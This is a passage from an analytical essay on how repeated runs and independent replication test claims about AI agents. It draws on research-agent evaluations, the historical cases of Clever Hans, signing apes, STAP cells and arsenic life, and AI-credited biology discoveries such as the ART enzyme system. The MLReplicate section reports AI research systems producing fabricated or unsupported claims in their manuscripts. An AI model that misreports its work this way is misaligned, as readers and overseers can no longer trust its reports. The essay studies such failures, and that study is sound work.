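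One run on each of ten tasks would do slightly better still, at 16 points, but it would not show whether results repeat. With two runs on each of five tasks, this agent would get matching results on all five 37% of the time, compared with 3% for an agent with an even chance of success on every task. Adding tasks also takes more work than repeating them, since each new task needs its own environment and grader.

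Five runs in each of two scaffolds can show that an agent does not need one particular scaffold, because a single success in each is enough. They are much worse at showing which scaffold is better. A difference in successes is statistically significant only if it is at least four, such as five against one. If one scaffold raised the true success rate from 30% to 80%, this comparison would detect the improvement only about a quarter of the time.

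More precise comparisons quickly become unaffordable. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that they would need 39 to 113 runs of each pairing to resolve the differences they observed between scaffolds. At $1,000 a run, each pairing would cost $39,000 to $113,000. Jarmak warns that a team cannot avoid this expense by reusing an estimate of variation from another model or set of tasks.

### Two unpublished research questions

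Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, combined several of these repetitions in one project. They introduced shadow evaluations, in which an agent works on the main question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result. Because the paper is unpublished, the agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

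The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The Personas question was whether testers can separate a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The TabPFN question concerned models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm for when such a model becomes less accurate on new data.

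Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in OpenClaw, with $3,000 for model fees, further credit for experiments, and open web access. The original deadline was five days. The two papers' authors helped set the budgets and wrote the research questions without hinting at a promising approach.

People intervened in three ways. They repaired a fault in OpenClaw, extended the run by a day after the agents had submitted drafts, and asked for a clearer rewrite. The agents did all the engineering themselves, including repairing computing environments and running hundreds of experiments.

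Both papers were clear rejections. On a scale from 1 to 6, the Personas paper scored 2 and the TabPFN paper scored 1. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, called its experiments and choice of methods "bizarre". In the TabPFN run, the agent tried a few of the model's internal signals, found that they did not work, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, knew from experience that these signals fail, but objected that a few failures could not establish the general conclusion.

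The transcripts suggest that the agents gave up on ideas too early. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never returned to a fundamentally different one. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

OpenClaw might have caused these failures, since the fault had forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the other. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with the same time and model budget. Sol also ran experiments that were too small, and it made no original contribution. It did use a real dataset whose contents had changed over time or between settings, whereas the Opus runs had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over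 two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

This check changed both the model and the scaffold, so if Sol had succeeded, it would have been unclear which change was responsible. Sol failed in similar ways, which makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the first failure. But the authors' published scores cover only the two Opus papers, and the researchers spent less time tuning Codex than OpenClaw.

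The project had five runs, including two early ones without private reasoning that the researchers considered too poor to send for review. Even if all five had repeated exactly the same task, zero successes would be compatible with a success rate of up to 52%. The results are good evidence that these agents did not succeed easily, but they cannot show that an agent is unable to answer such questions.

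The grading also needs to be repeated. Each paper had one main reviewer, who had already answered its question in another way and knew that an AI had written it. Kirgis and colleagues report that when NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions. They also disclose that some members of their core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. Other experts can regrade the Personas paper from the released materials, but the researchers are withholding the agent's TabPFN paper and detailed logs until the original study is public.

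The original Personas paper is now online, and an agent with web access could find it, so an exact rerun is no longer possible. The same method would still work with a new unpublished paper.

### Independent repeats of agent projects

Independent repeats of multi-day agent projects are rare. No other team appears to have published an exact rerun of the C compiler, Cursor browser or iPhone app projects. Outsiders have mostly tested the finished products. Those tests can confirm or correct a claim that agents did something once, but they do not show whether the agents could do it again.

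The closest attempt to repeat one of these projects came from embedding-shapes, the critic who had found that Cursor's browser code would not compile. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes how embedding-shapes spent three days directing a single Codex agent to build a basic browser. It had 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million in Cursor's project. When Willison opened his own blog in the new browser, everything was in the right place except for one missing image.

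This supports the claim that an agent can build a basic browser, and it suggests that Cursor did not need a huge number of agents to build one. It does not replicate the claim that agents can work for a week without human intervention, because a skilled programmer directed the work throughout.

Proposals for repeating the C compiler experiment would change its set-up. The programmer antirez questioned the choice of Rust and how little humans steered the agents. He would have given the agents processor documentation and research on compiler design. A better compiler from that set-up would be useful, but it would not show how often the original set-up succeeds.

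*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026), a broader independent test, gave six published research systems new tasks based on eight prize-winning papers. The systems produced 45 manuscripts from 48 attempts. Eight were too short to review, and an automated review accepted 10 of the remaining 37. Human experts read those 10 and mostly recommended rejection. They reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their evaluations.

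One of the systems, AI Scientist-v2, had no paper accepted in at most eight attempts. Its developers had earlier submitted three papers to a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. The later result does not refute that success, because Gaddipati and colleagues used different tasks and reviewers. Even under identical conditions, no acceptances in eight attempts would be compatible with one in three.

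## How repetition settled earlier disputes in biology

Biologists and psychologists have repeated disputed results for more than a century. Several of their best-known disputes began much as claims about agents do, with an impressive result that rested on a few observations or on something the experimenter did without noticing. Repeating the demonstration often didn't settle the dispute, because the hidden cause was still present. Researchers made progress when they changed one condition or looked at a fuller record.

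### Clever Hans

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, was exhibiting a horse named Hans in a Berlin courtyard. Thousands of people had watched Hans answer questions by tapping his right forefoot. He appeared to count, read, work out fractions and name the day of the week for any date. He could answer strangers correctly even when von Osten was away, which seemed to rule out a trick.

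That September, thirteen men, including a circus manager and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, observed Hans in two sessions of over four hours each. They found no deliberate signals and no unintentional signals of any familiar kind, and recommended a proper investigation. Many people took their report to mean that Hans could think.

Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst then ran the experiments. As he reported in *Clever Hans* (1911), he asked the same kinds of question both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know both.

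| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when nobody knew |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Pfungst next fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of trials when he could see the questioner and in 2 of 35 when he could not. An earlier test with smaller blinders, which von Osten had altered, gave much less clear results. In 39 of its 108 trials, nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge, and he got 72% of those right. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight would have put his success rate in such trials at 53%, and might have concluded that he needed no visual help.

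The signals were tiny movements. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began tapping. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner relaxed, their head rose a little, and Hans stopped. Pfungst could produce any answer this way. If he asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until 20, Hans tapped 20. In the laboratory, Pfungst then played the horse's part, tapping with his hand while 25 people in turn thought of a number. All but two made the telltale movement, usually less than a millimetre, and hardly any of them noticed they were doing it.

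Hans therefore had a remarkable ability, but it was not arithmetic. Pfungst thought it very unlikely that von Osten had cheated. Von Osten kept exhibiting Hans, and even spectators who knew which movements to look for reported seeing none. Some believers argued that the experiments had spoiled the horse's ability to think, but Stumpf replied that Hans performed as brilliantly as ever for his owner. A 1912 illustration in Skeptical Inquirer (2013) shows a man named Krall teaching another horse.

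Stumpf also took the result as support for the old view that horses and lower animals cannot think in concepts. One horse taught by one method is weak evidence for that. The trials refuted the claim about Hans, but another animal might have shown some grasp of number on a different test.

### Signing apes

Psychologists encountered unintentional prompting again when they tried to teach apes sign language. Allen and Beatrice Gardner raised a chimpanzee, Washoe, among people who used American Sign Language with her. In the best-known anecdote, somebody asked her what a swan was, and she signed "water", then "bird". If she combined the two signs to describe an animal that lives on water, she had invented a phrase.

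Terrace, Petitto and colleagues (1979), in *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?*, pointed out that both water and a bird were in view, so Washoe might have named one and then the other. Deciding between the two readings would require knowing whether she regularly put a describing sign before a noun, but the Gardners had published almost nothing about the order of her signs.

Terrace once believed that apes could make sentences. He submitted a paper claiming that his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, could do so, but withdrew it after watching slow-motion videotapes, according to *Why Chimpanzees Can't Learn Language* (Columbia University Press).

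The evidence from the chimpanzee Nim had looked much stronger than an anecdote. His teachers had recorded over 19,000 combinations of signs, and the order was far from random. Nim put a verb before "me" or his own name 788 times and after it only 158 times. Terrace and colleagues had also shown that a simple habit of putting certain signs first or last could not explain the patterns.

Nim's teachers had written down his signs but not their own. Terrace and colleagues studied three and a half hours of videotape that showed both sides of the conversation. In 39% of his replies, Nim repeated all or part of the teacher's last signs and added nothing, compared with 18% for young children. Only 7% of his utterances added something to what the teacher had signed, compared with 21% for children. The average length of his utterances did not increase over 19 months. One was sixteen signs long, but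 it consisted almost entirely of "give", "orange", "me" and "eat" in various orders.

Neither the teachers nor visiting experts fluent in sign language had noticed how much Nim depended on prompts. Terrace later told Columbia Magazine that his team had been so busy watching the chimp that "we weren't paying attention to the teacher". Another 19,000 entries in the same notebooks would not have revealed the problem, because the notebooks left out the teachers' prompts. A transcript of an agent's run is similarly incomplete if it leaves out what people typed.

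Terrace and colleagues then examined films of other apes. In one film, Washoe produced 35 sequences of two or more signs, each after a similar sign or a prompt from her teacher. She also signed the famous "baby in my drink", about a doll in a cup, just as her teacher pointed to the doll and then to the cup.

The Gardners and other ape-language researchers replied that Nim was a poor substitute for Washoe, because his many teachers kept changing and he was drilled heavily in a classroom. They also said that short edited films were not a fair sample. Terrace and colleagues had conceded that the films were limited, but assumed that film-makers would have chosen the best examples. The Gardners also had blind vocabulary tests, in which the person recording Washoe's sign could not see the picture she was naming. Those tests are good evidence that she could name things, but they don't show whether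 she could build sentences. Nim's failure could not rule out that an ape with better teaching would learn to build them. British Deaf News' *Can primates learn signs and acquire language?* still presents the "water bird" anecdote as a sign of intelligence.

### STAP cells

In January 2014 Haruko Obokata, a biologist at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, and her colleagues reported that a short acid bath could turn ordinary mouse cells into pluripotent cells, which can develop into any tissue of the body. They called the effect STAP, for "stimulus-triggered acquisition of pluripotency". Their strongest evidence was chimeras, mice grown partly from treated cells injected into an early embryo. They reported 64 from 264 injected embryos.

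Other laboratories soon failed to repeat the work. *Transient acid treatment cannot induce neonatal somatic cells to become pluripotent* describes a team that followed the most recent protocol and could not activate the gene that marks pluripotent cells. A group of several laboratories also reported failure. Neither report tested for chimeras, however. According to *Top Japan lab dismisses ground-breaking stem cell study* (2014), Obokata responded to such failures by saying that she had made STAP cells about 200 times and that it took a knack, which she was saving for future papers.

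RIKEN (2014) had announced in April that only third parties could verify the effect. But an outsider's failure was weak evidence as long as the method supposedly needed a secret skill. RIKEN therefore also had Obokata try it herself, between July and November. Aizawa, who supervised the test, describes it in *Results of an attempt to reproduce the STAP phenomenon* (2016). Obokata worked in new rooms with fresh materials, and expert witnesses attended the formal experiments. She prepared the cell clusters, and specialists injected them into embryos.

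The specialists injected 1,051 embryos and recovered 591. None was a chimera, although the rate in the original paper would have given about 250. Hitoshi Niwa, a co-author of the original work, led a separate attempt with liver cells. *Investigation of the cellular reprogramming phenomenon* (Niwa, 2016) reports no chimeras among 117 embryos recovered from 244 injections.

If each of the 591 embryos counted as an independent trial, the exact 95% interval for the success rate would run from 0% to 0.6%. That interval applies only to clusters like the ones Obokata made in this test. These may have differed from the original clusters, since glowing ones appeared about a tenth as often as in the original papers and most of those tested lacked the expected markers. The colleague who had made the original chimeras gave no technical advice. Aizawa did not claim to have proved STAP impossible, but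 he had shown that Obokata, the person best qualified to make the cells, could not do so under observation.

The supervised test also showed that the published method was incomplete. The papers described treatment with hydrochloric acid, but Aizawa reports that Obokata's team had most often used ATP instead, which appeared in their patent application. A laboratory that followed the papers exactly was therefore not repeating the team's usual procedure.

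Re-analysis of stored data and cells provided evidence of what had produced the original chimeras, which none of these reruns could do. *Quality control method for RNA-seq using single nucleotide polymorphism allele frequency* found that supposed STAP cells carried an extra copy of chromosome 8. The cells had supposedly come from newborn mice, but mice with the extra copy throughout their bodies die as embryos, so the cells were more probably laboratory-grown cells that resembled embryonic stem cells, an established kind of pluripotent cell. Bioscience Technology's *Mystery lingers over STAP acid bath stem cells* (2015) quotes a RIKEN panel that traced three STAP cell lines to particular lines of embryonic stem cells.

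An earlier RIKEN investigation had found that Obokata fabricated data, according to The Scientist's *STAP Author Can't Replicate Results*, and both papers were retracted in 2014. After the test, she said she was "extremely puzzled". The genetic match explained the results, but it alone cannot establish who introduced the embryonic stem cells or whether it was an accident.

### Arsenic-using bacteria

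Contamination is also the most likely explanation for a claim that *Science* published in 2010. Felisa Wolfe-Simon and her colleagues had found a bacterium, GFAJ-1, in California's Mono Lake. The journal's press release said the bacterium could "live and grow entirely off arsenic", according to Scientific American's *‘Arsenic Life’ Microbe Study Retracted after 15 Years of Controversy*. All known life uses phosphorus to build DNA, so a microbe that could use arsenic instead would have overturned a basic principle of biochemistry.

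Ventosa, a microbiologist at the University of Seville, distinguishes two claims that were conflated in the publicity. Some microbes tolerate high levels of arsenic, so it was not very surprising that this one did. The extraordinary claim was that it used arsenic in place of phosphorus.

Other researchers tested that claim in 2012 on the original team's strain, so nobody could object that they had used a different organism. Astronomy's *Science retracts controversial ‘arsenic life’ paper* reports that these researchers found no arsenic built into the strain's DNA. They thought the original samples had probably been contaminated and poorly purified. If DNA is not cleaned thoroughly, arsenic left over from the surrounding liquid can look like part of the DNA.

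*Science* retracted the "arsenic life" paper in July 2025 without alleging fraud. *Authors of controversial 2010 arsenic based life study clap back* explains that the journal had widened its rules and now considers retraction appropriate when a paper's experiments do not support its key conclusions. Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts 'arsenic life' paper* (2025) reports that the paper's authors stand by their findings and argue that the decision departs from good publishing practice.

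Some of the paper's critics also objected to the retraction. Steven Benner, a chemist who had disputed the claim at the 2010 press conference, said a journal should not retract a study that may be wrong but was not fraudulent (The Scientist, *Retraction of Controversial Arsenic-Life Paper Stirs Debate Among Scientists*). Rosie Redfield, another prominent critic, welcomed the retraction because the paper could mislead future researchers. Horizons' *Dispute about retracting an article* (2026) calls the decision a controversial precedent.

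The retraction added no evidence about the bacterium beyond the 2012 experiments, which had left the modest claim about tolerance intact. There is still disagreement about how a journal should mark an honest paper whose main conclusion has failed.

### Fifty cancer experiments

These four cases became famous because the claims failed, so they cannot show how often ordinary findings can be reproduced. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology addressed that question by repeating laboratory experiments from influential papers published between 2010 and 2012. Outside experts reviewed each plan before the replicating laboratories began collecting data.

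*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes why a project that aimed to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers completed only 50, from 23 papers. The data needed to calculate the size of an effect were publicly available for just four of the 193. None of the experiments was described in enough detail for another team to design a repeat without asking the original authors. For about a third of the experiments, those authors were unhelpful or did not reply.

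The completed experiments yielded 158 effects for comparison, 136 of them originally positive. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, found that the median positive effect was 85% smaller in the replications than in the original papers. They also scored effects on five yes-or-no tests of replication, such as whether the new result was statistically significant in the same direction. Of the effects they could score this way, 40% of the positive ones and 80% of the null ones passed at least three.

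Effects can shrink on repetition even when the original researchers did nothing wrong. Journals prefer striking results, and these are more likely to include some good luck, just as the best of several agent runs overstates the average. Rodgers and Collings, editors at the journal that published the project, concluded in *What have we learned?* (2021) that this kind of research is less reproducible than it should be.

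Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, accept that laboratories recommend too many false leads, but argue that the project leaves other questions open, including how often laboratories miss treatments that would work. The project provided little evidence on that question because it mostly repeated positive findings. The 50 completed experiments may also differ from the 143 that were never finished, and a repeat can fail because of a difference in the laboratory rather than an error in the original. In *Making sense of replications* (2017), Nosek and Errington, two of the project's leaders, acknowledge that it is hard to define what counts as the same method or the same result.

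The organisers published what happened to the unfinished work. According to *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project*, they had published plans for 29 papers and completed the replications for 18. For four of the other 11, work stopped before producing any result. Readers can therefore see how many replications were attempted as well as how many were completed.

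### What testers of agents can borrow

A person who helps an agent during a run is in much the same position as the people who questioned Hans. If a tester who knows the solution asks "Are you sure?" only after a wrong step, the agent can find the right path by changing course whenever it gets that question, and the tester may honestly report giving no hints. A helper who does not know the solution cannot leak it this way. Testers could also fix the wording and timing of all replies in advance, or compare runs with informed and uninformed helpers, as Pfungst did with his questioners.

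STAP and the cancer project show why a published protocol has to describe what the team actually did. In work on AI agents, the equivalent of Obokata's knack is a week of unrecorded prompt tuning, or a setting that everyone in one office knows to change. If outsiders fail to reproduce a result without knowing about such steps, they cannot tell whether the claim was false or their set-up was incomplete.

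It helps to agree on the test with the person making the claim. Obokata prepared the cells herself and Wolfe-Simon's team supplied the bacteria, so neither failure could easily be blamed on the starting material. A company could likewise confirm the model version, scaffold and budget before an outside team begins. But the claimant should not have final say over the controls. Pfungst got a clear answer about Hans only because he insisted on larger blinders than von Osten's.

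Researchers also need to count every attempt. Obokata reported 200 successes, but there was no public record of how many times she had tried, and "water bird" is one utterance out of an unknown number. Grabow, a member of the September group, later published many successes by Hans in trials where supposedly nobody knew the answer. Pfungst could not analyse them, because Grabow had not adequately described the conditions.

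Unlike Hans and Nim, an agent can be copied. Hans kept learning during the tests, and nobody could return him to an earlier state or raise Nim a second time. Testers who have an agent's model and a saved copy of its environment can start a hundred runs from the same point, unaffected by earlier tests, and change a single sentence in the prompt. The bacteria came closest to this, since the original team could send samples of the strain for others to grow. An open model can be shared in a similar way, but a model that only its owner can run is more like a cell line that never leaves the laboratory.

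An exact rerun also copies any hidden cause of the original success. If the answer is in the model's training data, or the grader accepts empty files, every such rerun may succeed for the same bad reason. The horse Clever Hans answered one stranger after another correctly, and each success strengthened the false belief that he could reason, until Pfungst asked questions that nobody in the courtyard could answer.

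## Disputed biological discoveries credited to AI

When Clever Hans tapped the right number, the answer was correct but the horse had not calculated it. A discovery credited to AI can also be correct without the AI having made it. Such a claim raises four questions, and each needs different evidence:

- Is the biology true? Laboratory tests answer this, whoever had the idea.
- Is it new? The answer lies in earlier papers, patents and unpublished work.
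- Did the AI find it? This depends on the prompts, the transcripts and what the model had learned in training.
- Would the AI find such things again? Only further runs can show this.

Each of these questions needs a separate answer, because a true finding may already have been known, and an AI that made a real discovery by itself may never make another.

### The search that found ART

In September 2026 Anthropic reported the first result from its new biology laboratory. Its agents had searched for new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Bacteria use some of these enzymes against viruses, and biotechnologists use them in genome engineering.

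Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, wanted to know whether a language model could look through billions of sequences for oddities. They explain that ordinary search software sorts sequences by features its developers chose in advance, so it misses anything odd that the developers did not think of. Experts catch such oddities by looking through the results, but nobody can do that for billions of sequences.

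*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how agents running Claude Mythos 5 in Claude Code searched a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks during the search. The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input and used 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens. The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

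Most news reports rounded these figures to 950 agents, 21 hours, 3,500 candidates and 20 finalists. Some also misdescribed what the agents had counted. Scripps News, which carried CNN's reporting, describes 3,500 reverse transcriptases, but the 3,564 were families of genes that might work alongside those enzymes. The search therefore did not narrow one list of 200,000 enzymes to 3,500 and then to 20.

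One of the reports described what Anthropic named array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. According to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, a supervising agent sent another to check the DNA just in front of the genes for an unusual group of these enzymes. The second agent loaded that DNA as a long plain-text string of the letters A, C, G and T. The instructions had not mentioned repeats, but the agent noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It then counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and wrote its report.

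ART occurs mainly in bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and especially in unusually large ones called jumbo phages. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene beside it, and an array of 3 to 21 evenly spaced copies of a short piece of DNA. The array resembles the one in CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing. In CRISPR, cells copy the array into short RNAs that guide an enzyme to its target. But ART has none of the *cas* genes that accompany CRISPR, and its repeats are 120 to 220 DNA letters apart, compared with about 30 in CRISPR.

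### Is the biology true?

The evidence is strongest for the array itself, because anyone with the DNA sequence can count the repeats. There is also good evidence that living cells copy it into RNA. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* describes two tests. The first used data that other researchers published in 2022 on the RNA made during infection by a phage called SA1. The array produced many short RNAs, which made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA fifteen minutes after infection. In the second, Anthropic's scientists put the array into a common laboratory bacterium and again found short RNAs.

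Anthropic has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses these RNAs. Nobody knows what the system does for the virus, and Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), last modified at the end of October, still describes its function as unknown.

Anthropic argues that ART may prove useful because only a handful of known systems share its features, and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. This is a good reason to study ART, but a handful is a small sample, and ART differs from CRISPR in its missing genes and its spacing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of "a molecular machine that we suspect could represent a new gene editing mechanism". Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that the results were very interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing. Feng Zhang of MIT, a pioneer of CRISPR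 editing, read the report before publication and called the work "genuinely intriguing". Both scientists' comments fit the evidence, but in writing of a "molecular machine", Amodei assumes that the three parts work together, which Anthropic has not yet tested.

### Is it new?

The enzyme was already known. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* cites a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* that described a similar reverse transcriptase and a neighbouring stretch of DNA that codes for no protein, both in a jumbo phage called MarsHill. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme. Anthropic claims it was the first to recognise the repeats, connect them with a partner gene, and propose that all three form one system.

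Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed that claim too. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, first published in *The New York Times*, gives his account. He came across the enzymes in 2022 and worked briefly as a consultant for ReNegade Therapeutics, which filed a patent in 2023 covering a number of reverse transcriptases, including these. He says he and his colleagues had also identified the RNA array and the associated protein more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. They had not published any of this.

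The newspaper's reporters reviewed messages, figures and other records of his research. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told them that he had discussed these systems with Mestre for years and that many people in the field knew of them. Anthropic replied that it was not aware of any previously published work describing ART.

Both accounts can be true. If they are, ART was new to the scientific literature but familiar to a small group of specialists. Anthropic can then claim the first public description of the complete system, but the claim in SMARTmania's headline that human scientists had missed the repeats would be wrong.

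Mestre's objection also makes the biology more believable, because a second team had found the same repeats beside the same enzymes. It adds less to the evidence about RNA, because both teams analysed the same 2022 infection data and an error in that experiment would have misled both.

### Did the AI find it?

An unpublished discovery can be an excellent test of an AI, as in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues. If Claude reached Mestre's result without access to his work, the match would be evidence of ability. But Mestre had been using Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on jumbotrons.

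He offered CNN two possible explanations for the match. Information from his work might have reached the model in training, or people might have guided the search much more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. He thinks the second is more plausible and says he cannot demonstrate the first. Anthropic responded to the first by saying that "Claude was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team has no access to them, according to The Irish Times. Outsiders cannot check this, but nobody has produced evidence against it.

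Mestre gives two reasons for suspicion, though he allows for coincidence. Anthropic used the same 2022 data as his team, and the RNA genes are so hard to tell from random sequence that he doubts agents could have found them so quickly. The first reason is weak if few experiments have recorded RNA during infection by a jumbo phage, since both groups would then have had little choice of data.

SMARTmania reports Anthropic's own tests, which are relevant to the second reason. When researchers gave the most capable models the DNA directly, the models recognised the array in at least 90% of trials. Yoon and colleagues also traced the recognition to particular signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. This suggests that the model could easily recognise the pattern once it had the sequence. However, a model that had learned about jumbotrons in training might do equally well, so a better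 test would use invented arrays that no biologist has described.

Leaked knowledge would have been most useful for deciding where to look, and on that point the evidence favours Anthropic. When Anthropic's team repeated the whole search ten times, the agents found the same group of enzymes nearly every time but never loaded the DNA in front of the enzymes' genes. A model that had learned to associate these enzymes with an array would probably have checked for an array at least occasionally. The argument is not conclusive, because a model can fail to recall something it has learned. Anthropic could strengthen the argument by testing a capable model whose training ended before Mestre's team identified the repeats, or by letting an outside auditor search the training data for Mestre's drafts.

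Some of the human guidance is easier to establish. People chose the enzyme family and the database, built the scaffold, and supplied five example reverse transcriptases. They also told the agents to look for unknown partner genes beside the enzymes. This was expert advice, since biologists already knew that bacterial reverse transcriptases often work with a neighbouring protein and with RNA encoded nearby. People later read the 19 reports, decided to pursue this one and did the experiments. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists and that Yoon used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR.

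According to the published account, nobody intervened during the 21.5 hours, and an agent noticed the repeats without being asked to look for them. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic's scientists did not describe their precise prompts, so readers cannot check how close the prompts came to suggesting the answer. Accounts also differ on who did the follow-up. The newspaper reports Anthropic's claim that the AI retrieved the 2022 infection data by itself, whereas SMARTmania says people led the follow-up analyses.

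Anthropic wrote in its announcement that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system, but also mentioned "high-level direction from our scientists". The claim in its preprint is weaker, that language models can "initiate biological discoveries". This wording fits best because the agent contributed an observation and a hypothesis within a search that experts had designed.

### Would it find such things again?

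The ten reruns are the most informative part of the report for anyone who wants to use such agents, and testers seldom publish repeats of a long run. None of the ten found the array, so the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate of a new search is 0% to 31%. The original search should be left out of that calculation because it became the subject of a paper only after it had succeeded.

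To find the array, an agent has to read the right DNA and then recognise the pattern:

chance of finding it = chance of reading the DNA × chance of recognising the array once read

The second factor is at least 0.9 for the best models, so nearly all the uncertainty is in the first. If a search had a 5% chance of success, a team would need about 14 searches for a 50% chance of finding the array. These would take 3 billion tokens in total if each search were as large as the original.

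Telling the agents to read the DNA around every unusual enzyme would probably help them find ART much more often. But a fair test of that instruction would need a different family of enzymes, in which nobody yet knows what there is to find.

The reruns measure how often the agents find ART, but laboratory researchers care about how often the agents find anything worth pursuing. A search that missed ART might have found another new system, and the original search produced 18 other reports. Specialists could grade the reports from all eleven searches without knowing which search each came from. The share of searches with at least one worthwhile report would measure usefulness much better than the number of reruns that found ART, which was zero in ten.

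Finkelstein expects agents to be good at this kind of work because they can rapidly follow a very large number of unproductive paths. On that view, a low success rate per search is tolerable as long as each search takes few resources and people can recognise a good report. In biology, recognising one takes a lot of work. Gustavo Sudre, who studies genomics and AI at King's College London, told CNN that most of the work lies between an "interesting pattern" and "useful knowledge", and each promising report needs that work.

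### Fifteen protein targets

A month before the ART announcement, Anthropic published a biological result that involved much more repetition. *Claude accelerates protein design* describes an experiment in which Claude designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work this way. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had to design binders from scratch for 15 targets, and eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports success on 14.

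Two outside laboratories did the measurements. Twist Bioscience's *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders* describes testing 1,260 designs across the 15 targets in less than three weeks. The other laboratory, Adaptyv, runs automated experiments. Adaptyv and Anthropic publicly released the protein sequences and measurements, so other researchers can make and retest the same proteins without access to Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that the study was still Anthropic's report on its own models and had not been peer reviewed.

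A target counted as a success if at least one design bound to it, which is an easy standard to meet with many designs. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports 1,320 designs and 354 confirmed hits, or about 88 designs per target and a hit rate of 27%. If only 5% of designs worked, and every target were equally hard, 88 attempts would still produce at least one binder 99% of the time. The score of 14 out of 15 is thus a kind of pass@88, and the hit rate is a better measure of design quality.

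The one target that failed had 88 misses in a row. If every target had a 27% hit rate, the chance of this would be less than one in a billion. The targets must therefore have differed greatly in difficulty, so the average hit rate is a poor guide to any particular target.

Claude's results across the 15 targets are very unlikely to be luck, and they support a broader claim than repeated runs on one target would. If the targets were a random sample of some larger class, the exact 95% confidence interval for Claude's success rate on that class would be 68% to 99.8%. But Anthropic chose the targets, and the success rate could be very different on harder ones. The study also doesn't show whether a second campaign against the same target would do as well, which matters to a laboratory interested in only one protein.

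The study does well on those of the four questions where ART does poorly. Laboratories can measure binding directly, so there is little doubt that many of the designs do what the claim says, although binding in a test is not enough to make a protein a medicine. There is little dispute about novelty, because nobody claimed to have discovered a new fact about nature.

Claude's contribution is less certain. Enterprise DNA describes the model as operating an existing scientific pipeline, so established design software did part of the work. The reported hit rates of 22% to 35%, depending on the set-up, are higher than the typical 10% to 15%, but that figure comes from projects with other targets. To isolate Claude's contribution, testers could run the same software on the same 15 targets with a fixed script in place of the model, and have the same laboratories measure the results.

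### Earlier claims

In 2023 Kim and colleagues published *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers* in *Nature Communications*. Their model, which was not an agent, used protein sequences to predict what enzymes do. They applied it to about 450 proteins of unknown function in the bacterium *E. coli*, tested three of the predictions in the laboratory, and reported that all three were right.

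Valérie de Crécy-Lagard, a microbiologist at the University of Florida, recognised one of the three. The model had predicted that a protein called YciO does the same job as another protein, TsaC. Earlier research had shown that the bacterium cannot live without TsaC even though it also has YciO, so YciO cannot be doing that job in the cell. The activity that Kim and colleagues had measured for YciO in a test tube was also more than 10,000 times weaker than TsaC's.

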